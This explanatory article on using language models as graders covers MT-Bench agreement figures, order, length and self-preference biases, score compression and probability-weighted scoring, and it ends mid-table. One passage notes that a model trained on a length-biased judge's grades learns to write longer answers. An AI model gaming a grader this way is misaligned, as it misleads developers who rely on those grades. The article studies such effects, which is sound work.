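# Grading language models with language models: named verdicts, numeric scores and the biases of model judges

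## Why language models are used to grade other models

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) and call the grading model the judge, or a model-based grader. The judge receives a prompt containing a task, an answer to it and some grading standards, and returns a score or a verdict. The practice became much more common after 2023, when Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

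Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain to a ten-year-old why we always see the same side of the Moon, and the chatbot writes: "Walk in a circle around a chair while always facing it. By the time you get back, you have turned right round once, yet the chair only ever saw your front. The Moon circles us the same way."

That answer is correct, and a child could act it out, but no simple program can establish either point. A program can check whether a number equals 42 or whether a piece of code passes its tests, and there is little reason to use anything else when a task allows that kind of check. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that grading by code is "by far the best grading method" for such tasks. But the Moon question has thousands of good answers with no phrase in common. A program that searched for "spin" or "rotation" would mark the answer above wrong.

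An older remedy is to write a known good answer, called a reference, and count the words it shares with the answer being graded. For example, the reference might be "The Moon spins once per orbit, so the same side always faces Earth." ROUGE-L, a version of the ROUGE measure designed for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, the answer m words and the reference n words, the score is 2L/(m + n). The chair answer has 38 words, the reference has 13, and the longest shared sequence has 4 ("the Moon … the same"), so the score is 8/51, or about 0.16. The false answer "The Moon never spins, so the same side always faces Earth" shares 10 of its 11 words with the reference and scores 20/24, or about 0.83. BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts shared runs of one to four words, also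 scores the false answer higher, giving it about 0.54 and the chair answer 0.

The same thing happens with real data. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined studies that count an answer as right when its ROUGE-L score reaches 0.3. Under that rule, a full sentence giving 1813 as the date of *Pride and Prejudice* fails against the reference "1813" because the extra words lower its score, while "23 episodes" passes against "24 episodes". For one small model answering questions that people had typed into Google, accuracy was 7.8% when measured by ROUGE and 39.0% when measured by a model judge. Measures that compare the meanings of words, such as BERTScore, don't fully solve the problem. In *ReplicatorBench* (2026), four people scored 53 pieces of extracted information from 0 to 3, and a model judge's scores matched theirs better than either ROUGE-L or BERTScore did. Researchers still use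 the old measures out of habit. *Order in the Evaluation Court* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) found BLEU in 87.4% of the machine translation papers it surveyed.

People can grade the chair answer well enough, but they have to be paid. For *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) wanted human ratings of 1,200 short texts. They hired 10 raters per text for half the set and 15 per text for the other half, at about £9.95 an hour. A batch of 50 took roughly ten minutes, so the whole job comes to around 50 hours of paid work, even though the texts were only a sentence or two long and needed no expertise to rate. A developer who compares new versions of a model every week would have to buy such ratings every week, and would have to hire doctors or lawyers to rate medical or legal answers.

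A model judge is far cheaper than a human grader. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models cost between $0.37 and $4.11 per 1,000 checks, where each check tested one answer against one requirement. Longer material costs more to judge. In *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark in which AI agents try to replicate machine learning papers, judging one submission cost about $66, still well below the cost of an expert.

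### What a judge receives and what it returns

The judge's prompt contains the original task, the answer to be graded, a rubric (the written standards the judge should apply), and often a reference answer. It also specifies the output format, since a program usually has to read the result.

These prompts vary widely in length. In their shortest prompt for rating sentiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff give a scale from 1 to 7, explain what 1, 4 and 7 mean, and ask for a whole number. Their longest prompt for grading exam answers contains the question, the verified answer and the proposed response, followed by rules (algebraically equivalent forms count as correct, and one missing part makes the whole response false), a five-step procedure and 14 worked examples. The output is either TRUE or FALSE.

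The Moon answer could go to a judge in any of these formats:

| Format | What the rubric asks for | Possible output for the chair answer |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric score | A rating of the explanation from 1 (useless) to 10 (excellent) | 7 |
| Named verdict | "Correct" if the explanation is true and answers the question; "incorrect" if it contains a false claim; "not attempted" if it gives no explanation | Correct |
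| List of criteria | Conveys that the Moon turns once per orbit; uses words a ten-year-old knows; says how long an orbit takes | Met; met; not met |
| Pairwise comparison | The better of two explanations, A (the chair answer) and B, or a tie | A |

Scores, named verdicts and lists of criteria are all forms of single-answer grading, in which the judge sees one answer at a time. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt.

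The 7 is compact, and a developer can average such scores over a thousand prompts, but it doesn't show what was missing or what an 8 would have needed. A named verdict has a written definition, so a person can apply the definition to the same answer and dispute the result. Named verdicts give less detail, however, because the chair answer and a dull textbook sentence would both be graded "correct". Criteria recover some of that detail if someone writes good ones, often afresh for every prompt. Pairwise comparison doesn't require the developer to define an absolute standard, but a bad answer can still win if the other one is worse.

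Product teams seem to find scores alone of limited use. One practitioner interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) found model grading most useful when it "gives examples of how it's strong or weak in that area" and less useful when it returned scores.

The choice of labels also determines what can be counted later. The judge in *The Illusion of Progress* could return "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse", and the paper counted every refusal as a hallucination, meaning a made-up answer. Because the judge gave refusals their own label, a reader who thinks declining to answer is better than inventing something can still count the two separately, which a single score for each answer would not have allowed.

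### How a model produces a score

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a digit. At each step it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, converts those numbers into probabilities, and a sampling procedure draws one token. With z for a token's number and T for a setting called the temperature, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

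where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

When a judge has read the chair answer and is about to print its score, its probabilities at a temperature of 1 might be 15% for "6", 50% for "7", 30% for "8" and 5% for "9". It will then print 7 about half the time, and someone who runs the same prompt again may well get an 8. At a temperature of 0.5, "7" rises to about 68% and "8" falls to about 25%. Near zero, the judge prints 7 almost every time. Researchers choose the temperature to suit the purpose. *The Illusion of Progress* ran the models that answered the questions at 1.0 to get ten varied answers and at 0.1 to get one best answer.

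A low temperature raises a judge's test-retest reliability (how often it gives the same verdict on the same item) but doesn't make it more accurate. If "7" is the most likely token for a mediocre answer, a judge at low temperature will give that answer a 7 almost every time, even if the score is too high. The printed score also doesn't show how probable it was, because a 7 sampled with 50% probability looks the same as one sampled with 99% probability.

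The 7 is a likely continuation of the prompt, given what the model learned in training about how people write and grade. The procedure doesn't measure the answer against a fixed standard, so a judge may not use the whole scale, and the steps between scores may not be equal. If good and mediocre answers both get 7s and 8s, the judge is using only a narrow part of the scale, which is called score compression. A tendency to score near the middle is called centrality, and a tendency to grade too generously is called leniency.

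A judge model samples a named verdict the same way it samples a numeric score, but with probabilities spread over "correct" and "incorrect" instead of digits, so verdicts can also vary between runs. Many current judges write out some reasoning before the verdict. Each token of that reasoning is also sampled, so two runs can diverge long before either reaches the grade.

### Where judges are in use

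In research, language models acting as judges now do much of the grading of free-form text. Yang and colleagues found them in more than 40% of papers on dialogue generation in 2025. Translation researchers have rarely used them, with 31 papers in six years. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found judges in half of the papers on long-form text that its team read by hand. Benchmarks also rely on them. The judge in *PaperBench* checks each requirement of a long rubric separately. A whole submission often does not fit in the judge's input, so it first ranks the submitted files by relevance and keeps the top ten.

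Companies use judges to test products before release. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) describes how the video-editing company Descript moved from grading by hand to model graders. Its product team wrote the criteria, which are not breaking things, doing what the user asked and doing it well, and people periodically recalibrate the graders. But human checks were more common than judges in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of teams running AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Of the 31 teams that answered the question on evaluation, 74% relied on human checks and 52% on a judge, with considerable overlap. The sample was small and came partly from the researchers' own networks. In the interviews, every team with a judge paired it with human review, and some sent low-confidence verdicts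 to experts and spot-checked the rest.

Model judges are also used to monitor systems after release. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) draws on two and a half years of such monitoring. For one agent, the judge alone was right about whether the agent had completed its task 75.6% of the time, compared with 67.9% for human reviewers alone and 82.1% for the two together. However, the judge recognised only 53.8% of the completed tasks, while the reviewers recognised 73.1%. The figures have no confidence intervals, so the ranking may not be reliable, but they suggest that the judge and the reviewers make different mistakes.

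A judge's biases matter most in training, where they change the model itself rather than just distorting a test score. Developers use the judge's grades as a reward, and the model shifts towards whatever earns high grades. If the judge grades longer answers higher than their content deserves (length bias), the model learns to write longer answers. Judges can also grade an answer higher because of its place in the prompt (position bias) or because they or a related model wrote it (self-preference).

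### How often researchers check the judge

The obvious way to check a model judge is to have people grade a sample of the same answers and measure how often it agrees with them, preferably with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa that corrects for chance agreement. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report that fewer than 8% of language-generation studies that use a model judge validate it against human judgment. They take this figure from Yang and colleagues, who calculated it with a different denominator.

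Yang and colleagues started from 14,171 conference papers published between 2020 and 2025 and narrowed them to 3,334 on the most common language-generation tasks. Of those, 679 used a model judge, 433 used both a judge and human evaluation, and 254 explicitly compared the two. The abstract's phrase "<8% of papers comparing the two" is easy to misread as a share of the papers that used a judge. The 8% is 254 divided by all 3,334 papers, most of which never used a judge and so had nothing to validate. Among the 679 that did use one, the share is 37.4%.

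So the gap is smaller than the quoted figure implies, though more than three in five papers that used a judge still didn't report comparing it with people. Language models produced this count by reading the papers and filling in a questionnaire. People also read 110 of the papers, and the models' answers on whether a paper used a judge matched theirs 95% of the time. The models' answers on whether a paper compared its judge with people were not checked this way.

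A narrower survey, *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), found a lower rate of checking judges against people. Of 67 papers on measuring a model's uncertainty, 61 used an automated judge to decide correctness, and only 14 of those (23%) checked the judge against people. The survey counts word-overlap measures as automated judges, along with language models. There is also no clear trend towards more checking. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* found that at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, the share of papers using both judges and people to assess the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025.

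When researchers did make the comparison, the results were middling. The correlations that Yang and colleagues collected averaged between 0.47 and 0.71 for overall quality, depending on the statistic, and 0.35 for fluency, where 1 means perfect agreement in ranking and 0 means none.

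## MT-Bench: the 2023 test of GPT-4 as a grader

In March 2023 a group of researchers, many of them at UC Berkeley, released a chatbot called Vicuna and used GPT-4 to grade its answers. Other teams soon took up the method, before anyone had systematically studied how well GPT-4's grades matched people's. The Vicuna group published such a study in June, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023). They compared the verdicts of GPT-4 and two weaker judges with several thousand human votes, and tested the judges for the biases that researchers still look for today.

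MT-Bench's developers wanted a new way of grading because existing tests missed what users noticed. They had made Vicuna by training Meta's LLaMA further on conversations shared by ChatGPT users. The two models behaved very differently in conversation, but their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were close: 47.0 for LLaMA-13B and 52.1 for Vicuna-13B. When asked for three ways in which the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life, LLaMA repeated itself about the money supply, while Vicuna gave three separate examples with explanations. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer, as most people would. It also called that answer accurate, although Vicuna had claimed that bond purchases may push interest rates up, when they tend to push them down.

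### The questions and the prompts

MT-Bench, short for multi-turn benchmark, consists of 80 questions that the researchers wrote by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science, and humanities and social science. Every question has a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Another gives f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), then for an x that makes f(x) zero. Since f(2) is zero, a model that got the first part right already has the answer to the second.

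Follow-up questions made grading harder. The researchers first tried giving GPT-4 the two turns in separate prompts. In one case, a user asked for five artworks to adapt for children and then for a detailed plan of the second idea. One assistant correctly planned its own second idea, based on a Dalí painting, but GPT-4 marked it down because the other assistant's second idea was the Mona Lisa. Putting both full conversations into one prompt greatly reduced such mix-ups.

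Under the pairwise comparison prompt, the judge should consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The judge must write a short explanation and then print A, B or C, where C means a tie.

The prompt for grading one answer lists the same six qualities and requires a short explanation and a rating from 1 to 10. It doesn't define any of the ten ratings, explain how to weigh creativity against accuracy, or even specify that 10 is the best score. The only rating in the prompt is a 5, which illustrates the output format.

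The group still chose this prompt for its public leaderboard, mainly because the alternative needs many more judgments. *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), the launch post from the group's research organisation, LMSYS, covered 28 models. Grading each model's 160 answers separately takes 4,480 judgments. Comparing all 378 pairs of models takes 60,480, or twice that if the judge sees each pair of answers in both orders. A model's MT-Bench score was the average of its 160 ratings. GPT-4 came first with 8.99, followed by GPT-3.5 with 7.94 and Claude-v1 with 7.90. LLaMA-13B came last with 2.61.

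### How often GPT-4 agreed with people

To check GPT-4's judgments, the researchers collected answers from six models: LLaMA-13B, two models built on it (Alpaca-13B and Vicuna-13B), Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 itself. They paid 58 people, mostly graduate students, about $35 an hour to compare pairs of these answers under instructions much like GPT-4's. The participants cast around 3,000 votes, which LMSYS (2023) later released.

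The study defined agreement between two kinds of judge as the probability that a randomly chosen judge of each kind would cast the same vote on a randomly chosen question. For agreement among people, the two judges had to be different people.

Ties make a large difference to this number, so the study calculated it in two ways. One version keeps all three outcomes (A, B and tie), and random voting would give 33% agreement. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and if its verdict changed with the order, the researchers counted that as a tie. The other version drops every comparison in which either side voted for a tie, which raises the random figure to 50%. To include single-answer grading, they converted its ratings into wins and ties. These are the results for the first turn, with the number of votes in brackets:

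| Who is compared | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (pairwise) and a person | 66% (1,343) | 85% (859) |
| GPT-4 (single-answer) and a person | 60% (1,280) | 85% (739) |
| Claude-v1 (pairwise) and a person | 54% (1,341) | 85% (648) |
| Two people | 63% (721) | 81% (479) |

The study is best known for two agreement rates, 85% between GPT-4 and people and 81% between two people, which suggest that GPT-4 agrees with people more than they agree with each other. Those rates exclude ties. With ties included, GPT-4's lead is only three points, and on the second turn it disappears (66% for GPT-4 and 67% for two people). The tied votes aren't quite comparable either, because the instructions asked people to use the tie button sparingly and GPT-4's prompt didn't.

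Excluding ties also hides a judge's weaknesses. In the right-hand column, Claude-v1 matches GPT-4's 85%, even though its verdict often depended on which answer came first. A verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie, so the calculation leaves those cases out. Claude-v1's figure therefore covers only the 648 comparisons in which it chose the same answer in both orders, against 859 for GPT-4.

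A judge can also agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues pointed this out and calculated how often a person agrees with the majority of voters, which is the most that any judge could achieve. On the first turn, this maximum was 90% without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4 was five points below it without ties and fifteen below with them. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) found in software-engineering data that other features of such comparisons can also make a judge look better than people when it isn't.

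*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reanalysed the same votes and found a clearer advantage for people. It used the 761 comparisons that had at least two human votes and kept the ties. People matched the majority vote 82.7% of the time and GPT-4 67.1%. The figure for people is probably too high, since each person's own vote helps to form the majority. But people also had a higher Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, at 0.478 against GPT-4's 0.396.

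Excluding ties, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, so many of the choices were easy. A developer comparing two versions of the same model should expect agreement closer to 70%.

The researchers also checked the model judges against 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, their public website where users put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. GPT-4 agreed with these users 64% of the time when ties were included and 87% when they were excluded. GPT-3.5 agreed with them 54% and 83% of the time, respectively.

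During the MT-Bench voting, people who disagreed with GPT-4 read its explanation. They called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better. GPT-4 may well have pointed out mistakes that people had missed, but a fluent argument can also persuade people when it is wrong, and the experiment couldn't separate these two effects.

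### Order, padding and a judge's own answers

The study then tested three judges for bias:

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer | Preferred the padded answer | Win rate it gave itself, compared with human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 91.3% | 25% higher |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 91.3% | No sign of favouring itself |
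| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 8.7% | 10% higher |

To test the effect of order, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, then showed each judge the resulting 80 pairs of similar answers in both orders. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first in three quarters of the pairs. When the researchers swapped the assistants' names in the prompt, its consistency rose to 56.2% and it leaned towards the second answer, so part of its original preference was for the label "Assistant A". The small remainder in the table is output in the wrong format.

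This was a hard test because the two answers in some pairs were so alike that people couldn't have chosen between them either. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it gave the same verdict in both orders 98.8% of the time. With GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, which were close in quality, it did so 67.5% of the time. Consistency also varied by type of question, from 86% for maths and coding to 42% for writing and 36% for humanities.

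Telling the judge to ignore the order seems to have done little. GPT-4's consistency fell only from 65.0% to 62.5% with a shorter prompt that omitted both this instruction and the request for an explanation. Adding three worked examples of good judgments raised it to 77.5%, but GPT-4's agreement with people stayed about the same and the longer prompt cost four times as much. So the researchers ran the judge twice with the answers swapped and declared an answer the winner only if it won both times. In Arena-Hard, a later benchmark from the same group, the judge also sees both orders.

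To test for length bias, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword the list without adding any information, then put the reworded items in front of the original ones, so that a list of five became a list of ten. In one example, an answer about the central dogma of molecular biology explains transcription and translation twice, and GPT-3.5 rated this padded version as more detailed. Despite an instruction to disregard length, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two.

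GPT-4's failure rate of 8.7% comes from only 23 answers, so the true rate could be as high as about 28%. Repetition is also the crudest kind of padding, and a judge that detects a repeated list can still overrate an answer lengthened with marginal detail. Later work on the AlpacaEval benchmark tried to correct for this problem.

To test for the third bias, which the study calls self-enhancement, the researchers compared each model's win rate according to each judge with its win rate according to people. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 gave themselves higher win rates than people gave them, but they also gave some other models higher win rates than people did. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

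Zheng and colleagues couldn't tell whether model judges favor their own answers, because they had little data and the differences were small. A controlled experiment would need to show the judge the same answer in its own style and in another model's, and they saw no easy way to change an answer's style without also changing its quality.

Comparing win rates is also difficult because people make mistakes when they vote, and these mistakes pull every win rate towards 50%. Suppose GPT-4's answers really are better in 80% of comparisons, and people pick the wrong answer one time in ten. People would then give GPT-4 a win rate of 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), while a judge that made no mistakes would give it 80%. GPT-4 was the strongest of the six models, so part of the extra 10% it gave itself could have come from making fewer mistakes than people. This explanation works less well for Claude-v1,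 which was a very inconsistent judge.

### Grading maths with a reference answer

GPT-4 made surprising mistakes when grading simple arithmetic. In one problem, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. One assistant answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 correctly set up the sum as 100 + 90 + 90, but gave the total as $295 and judged the second assistant right. The correct total is $280, which GPT-4 found easily when given the problem without the assistants' answers.

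The proposed answers had misled GPT-4, since a confidently stated "$295" in the prompt makes the model more likely to write "$295" itself. To measure the effect, the researchers gave GPT-4 ten maths questions with answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, in both orders, for 20 judgments. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of them.

Having the judge solve the problem itself before looking for mistakes cut the failures to 6, but the assistants' answers were still in its prompt. On a question about how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10, one assistant answered 20 instead of the correct 19. GPT-4's supposedly independent solution followed that assistant's working almost word for word and also arrived at 20.

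Having GPT-4 solve the problem and grade the answers in separate prompts worked better. GPT-4 first solved the problem without seeing the assistants' answers. The researchers then put its solution in the judge's prompt as a reference and asked GPT-4 to compare both assistants' answers with it. With this method, called reference-guided grading, failures fell from 14 to 3 out of 20. The test was tiny, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

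The method depends on the quality of the reference. If the model can't solve the problem, its reference will be wrong and it may then penalise correct answers. Inflection AI reported in *Inflection-2.5* (2024), its announcement of a new model, that nearly 25% of MT-Bench's reasoning, maths and coding examples had wrong reference solutions or questions with flawed premises. The company published a corrected version.

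### What has changed since 2023

MT-Bench soon became too easy for the best chatbots. GPT-4's score of 8.99 out of 10 had left little room for higher scores, and by April 2024 many models scored near the top. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well MT-Bench and Arena-Hard separated 20 leading models. It counted two models as separated if the 95% confidence intervals of their scores did not overlap. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the pairs, compared with 87.4% for Arena-Hard.

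The human votes are also no longer a good test of judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on them, some released as recently as March 2026, and all of them matched people on 79% to 85% of the comparisons without ties. The original GPT-4 had already reached 85%. Much better judges can't score much higher, because the voters disagree with each other. Newer judges do score higher on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct answers, where Cohen's kappa rises from 0.309 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 0.606 for GPT-5.4 and 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. On the MT-Bench votes, the same three models score 0.451, 0.457 and 0.489.

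## Where the scores fall when a model rates one answer at a time

In experiments, model judges tend to use a narrow part of the rating scale, but its position varies with the task and the judge. On a scale from 1 to 10, ratings of chatbot answers are mostly between 7 and 9. Ratings in some other tasks cluster at the midpoint, as is commonly claimed of model judges in general. Many judges give student essays lower scores than human graders do.

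### Sevens and eights for chatbot answers

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) tested twelve judges, three of them trained specifically for judging, on 5,000 prompts from a public collection used to train chatbots. Each prompt comes with two answers, one of which GPT-4 preferred. The judges rated each answer without seeing the other one or a reference. They used scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10, and gave each answer ten ratings at a temperature of 0.7.

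On the ten-point scale, the preferred answers nearly always scored high, often above 8. The rejected answers scored only slightly lower, averaging between 7 and 8 with two of the larger judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1.

Because good and bad answers got such similar scores, ties were common. On the five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs, tied the two answers in 42.5%, and scored the preferred answer lower in 7.4%. InternLM2.5 20B tied 69% of pairs. With the ten-point scale, Llama's ties fell to 27.1% and it scored the preferred answer higher in 61.2% of pairs, but it also scored the preferred answer lower more often, in 11.7%. Some of the ties may have been fair, since two answers to an easy question can be equally good and this collection doesn't allow for ties.

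A simple calculation shows how a narrow band produces ties. Suppose a judge gives 5% of answers a 6, 45% a 7, 40% an 8 and 10% a 9. The chance that two random answers get the same score is the sum of the squares:

0.05² + 0.45² + 0.40² + 0.10² = 0.375.

Two scores tie 37.5% of the time, compared with 10% if the judge used all ten scores equally often. Even a judge that used only three scores equally often would produce fewer ties, about 33%.

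A developer who wants the best of several answers to one prompt may have to pick at random among those scored 8. Such ties matter less for averages over many prompts, because small differences add up. GPT-4's ratings on MT-Bench still put the best and worst models more than six points apart.

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate summaries of news articles from 1 to 100. Most scores fell between 70 and 100, with peaks at 90 and 95 and smaller ones at other round numbers. GPT-4's ratings agreed best with those of human experts on a scale from 1 to 10, with an average rank correlation of 0.428, compared with 0.339 for 1 to 5 and 0.383 for 1 to 100. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has since studied such effects of the scale across many judges.

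### Midpoints, missing extremes and harsh marks

*When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) reports the clearest cluster at the midpoint. In the study, GPT-5-mini rated the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from prompts that each named one executive and their company. The five levels had names common in staff appraisals, from "Unsatisfactory" to "Outstanding / Exceptional". GPT-5-mini gave 60.6% of the executives the middle level, "Meets Expectations". Two executives picked at random would have the same rating about half the time.

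Naming the levels does not by itself spread out the ratings. Rilke and Sliwka also tried a scale defined by shares, on which 5 meant the best 20% of S&P 500 executives, 4 the next 20%, and so on down to the worst 20%. GPT-5-mini put 0.2% of the executives on the lowest level instead of 20%. The table gives both sets of ratings and human ratings of 2,540 US managers at a multinational firm. It also includes results from another of Rilke and Sliwka's experiments, on workers who typed out text from hard-to-read images.

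| People rated | Rater | Scale | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | GPT-5-mini | Named levels | 0.0% | 0.4% | 60.6% | 36.8% | 2.2% |
| Chief executives | GPT-5-mini | Fifths | 0.2% | 3.4% | 49.3% | 33.6% | 13.5% |
| Managers | People | Firm's own five levels | 0.0% | 1.5% | 64.0% | 32.8% | 1.7% |
| Typing workers | GPT-5-mini | Named levels | 7.7% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 17.7% | 5.8% |
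| Typing workers | GPT-5-mini | Fifths | 22.3% | 17.3% | 15.8% | 22.3% | 22.3% |

Nobody knows the right rating for each chief executive, and GPT-5-mini rated them from memory alone. A judge with little information about someone has good reason to choose the middle, which could explain centrality but not leniency. On the scale of fifths, GPT-5-mini put 47.1% of the executives on the top two levels and 3.6% on the bottom two.

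*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores with human scores on a test for cognitive impairment. Doctors ask patients to draw a clock face, and score the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers gave several models 597 drawings, about 100 for each score. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 they had scored 5. Its scores were often one point in from the ends of the scale, but they didn't cluster at the midpoint.

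Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a reluctance to give extreme scores, since GPT-5 did give a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4. But it gave a 5 to only 22 of the drawings that deserved one, so it may have been unable to tell 4s from 5s. Any imprecise rater's scores also move towards the middle at the ends of a scale, because a mistake on a 0 can only raise the score and a mistake on a 5 can only lower it. An image model trained on human-scored drawings made errors towards the middle on 25.6% of the drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. Reluctance could explain that difference, but probably not all of GPT-5's errors towards the middle.

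On student essays, model judges are often harsh rather than lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared 12 judges with human graders on 2,377 essays. On practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, marked out of 1,000, eleven of the twelve gave lower average marks than people did. The harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points lower. On the English essays, every judge was harsher than the trained human raters.

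Score compression was less consistent. Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human rater's marks and compared the judges with a second rater, which removes the drift that imprecise marks cause. In two of the four sets of essays, the judges were relatively generous to weak essays and hard on strong ones. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth, a set of long narratives, showed the reverse. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also found compression in essay marking. Human raters gave a 4 or a 5 in 25.4% of their ratings, while none of five judges gave those scores in more than 9.3% of its ratings on any trait.

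A judge can also use very few values across a wide range. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had 26 models and three examiners grade the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam, in half points from 0 to 10. The examiners' scores ran from 0 to 9. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nine answers a 3.5 and six a 7.5, so a reader who saw only its average, 5.1, could wrongly conclude that its scores clustered in the middle.

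The official grading rules probably explain the two numbers. They define eight tiers, each with its own score range, and the judge picks a tier and then a score within that range. One tier runs from 2 to 5 and another from 7 to 8, so 3.5 and 7.5 are their midpoints. When Haiku graded all 150 answers in the study, it also gave a few 1.5s and 5.5s, which are the midpoints of two more tiers. It seems to have chosen a tier for each answer, usually one of the same two, and then given the midpoint as the score. Its written justifications were still coherent legal analyses, so a developer who read only those would have missed the problem.

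### The same answer can get a different score

Small random changes matter more when scores fall within a narrow band. If one answer usually gets a 7 and a better one usually gets an 8, a one-point change in either score can produce a tie. Girrbach and colleagues looked at the ten scores each judge gave an answer and counted how often the most frequent score appeared. The most consistent judges gave that score 70% to 80% of the time. Prometheus-v2, a small model trained for judging, and Llama 8B did so only 40% to 50% of the time.

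Stureborg and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to compare this kind of instability with disagreement among people. GPT-4's repeated ratings of the same summaries agreed less with one another (alpha of 0.587) than the ratings of different human experts did (0.659).

Replacing numbers with labels doesn't remove the instability. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three judges label summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the original article, in three identical runs. Agreement between the runs, measured by alpha, was 0.326 for Llama 3.1, 0.628 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.788 for Qwen3. A majority vote over the three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than a typical single run. Turning off random sampling made each judge repeatable but no more accurate.

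More runs can't correct a judge that is consistently harsh or generous. When Sunkavalli lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0, no judge's average mark on the Brazilian essays moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5. A school that upgraded its judge from one to the other between terms would have seen marks fall sharply even if the writing hadn't changed.

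### Scoring with the probabilities instead

Girrbach and colleagues tried to avoid both ties and random variation by using the probabilities behind the printed score. The judge's prompt asks for a number and nothing else. Instead of sampling that number, a program reads the probability of each possible score and computes the average, weighting each score by its probability:

S = Σ n · p(n),

where n runs over the scores on the scale and p(n) is the probability that the judge's next token is n.

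With the probabilities from the earlier example, the weighted score of the chair answer about the Moon is

6 × 0.15 + 7 × 0.50 + 8 × 0.30 + 9 × 0.05 = 7.25.

Suppose a duller answer has probabilities of 35% for a 6, 50% for a 7 and 15% for an 8. Its weighted score is 6.8. At a temperature near zero, the judge would print 7 for both answers. The weighted scores rank the chair answer higher, and they are the same every time.

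Girrbach and colleagues tested the method on ten collections of answer pairs. They also tried asking the model whether the answer was good and using the probability of "yes" as the score. The table shows how often each method ranked the better answer higher, averaged over the ten collections. Ties between printed scores were broken at random.

| Judge | Printed score, 1 to 10 | Probability-weighted score | Probability of "yes" |
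|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76% | 71% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen3 32B | 75% | 57% | 80% |

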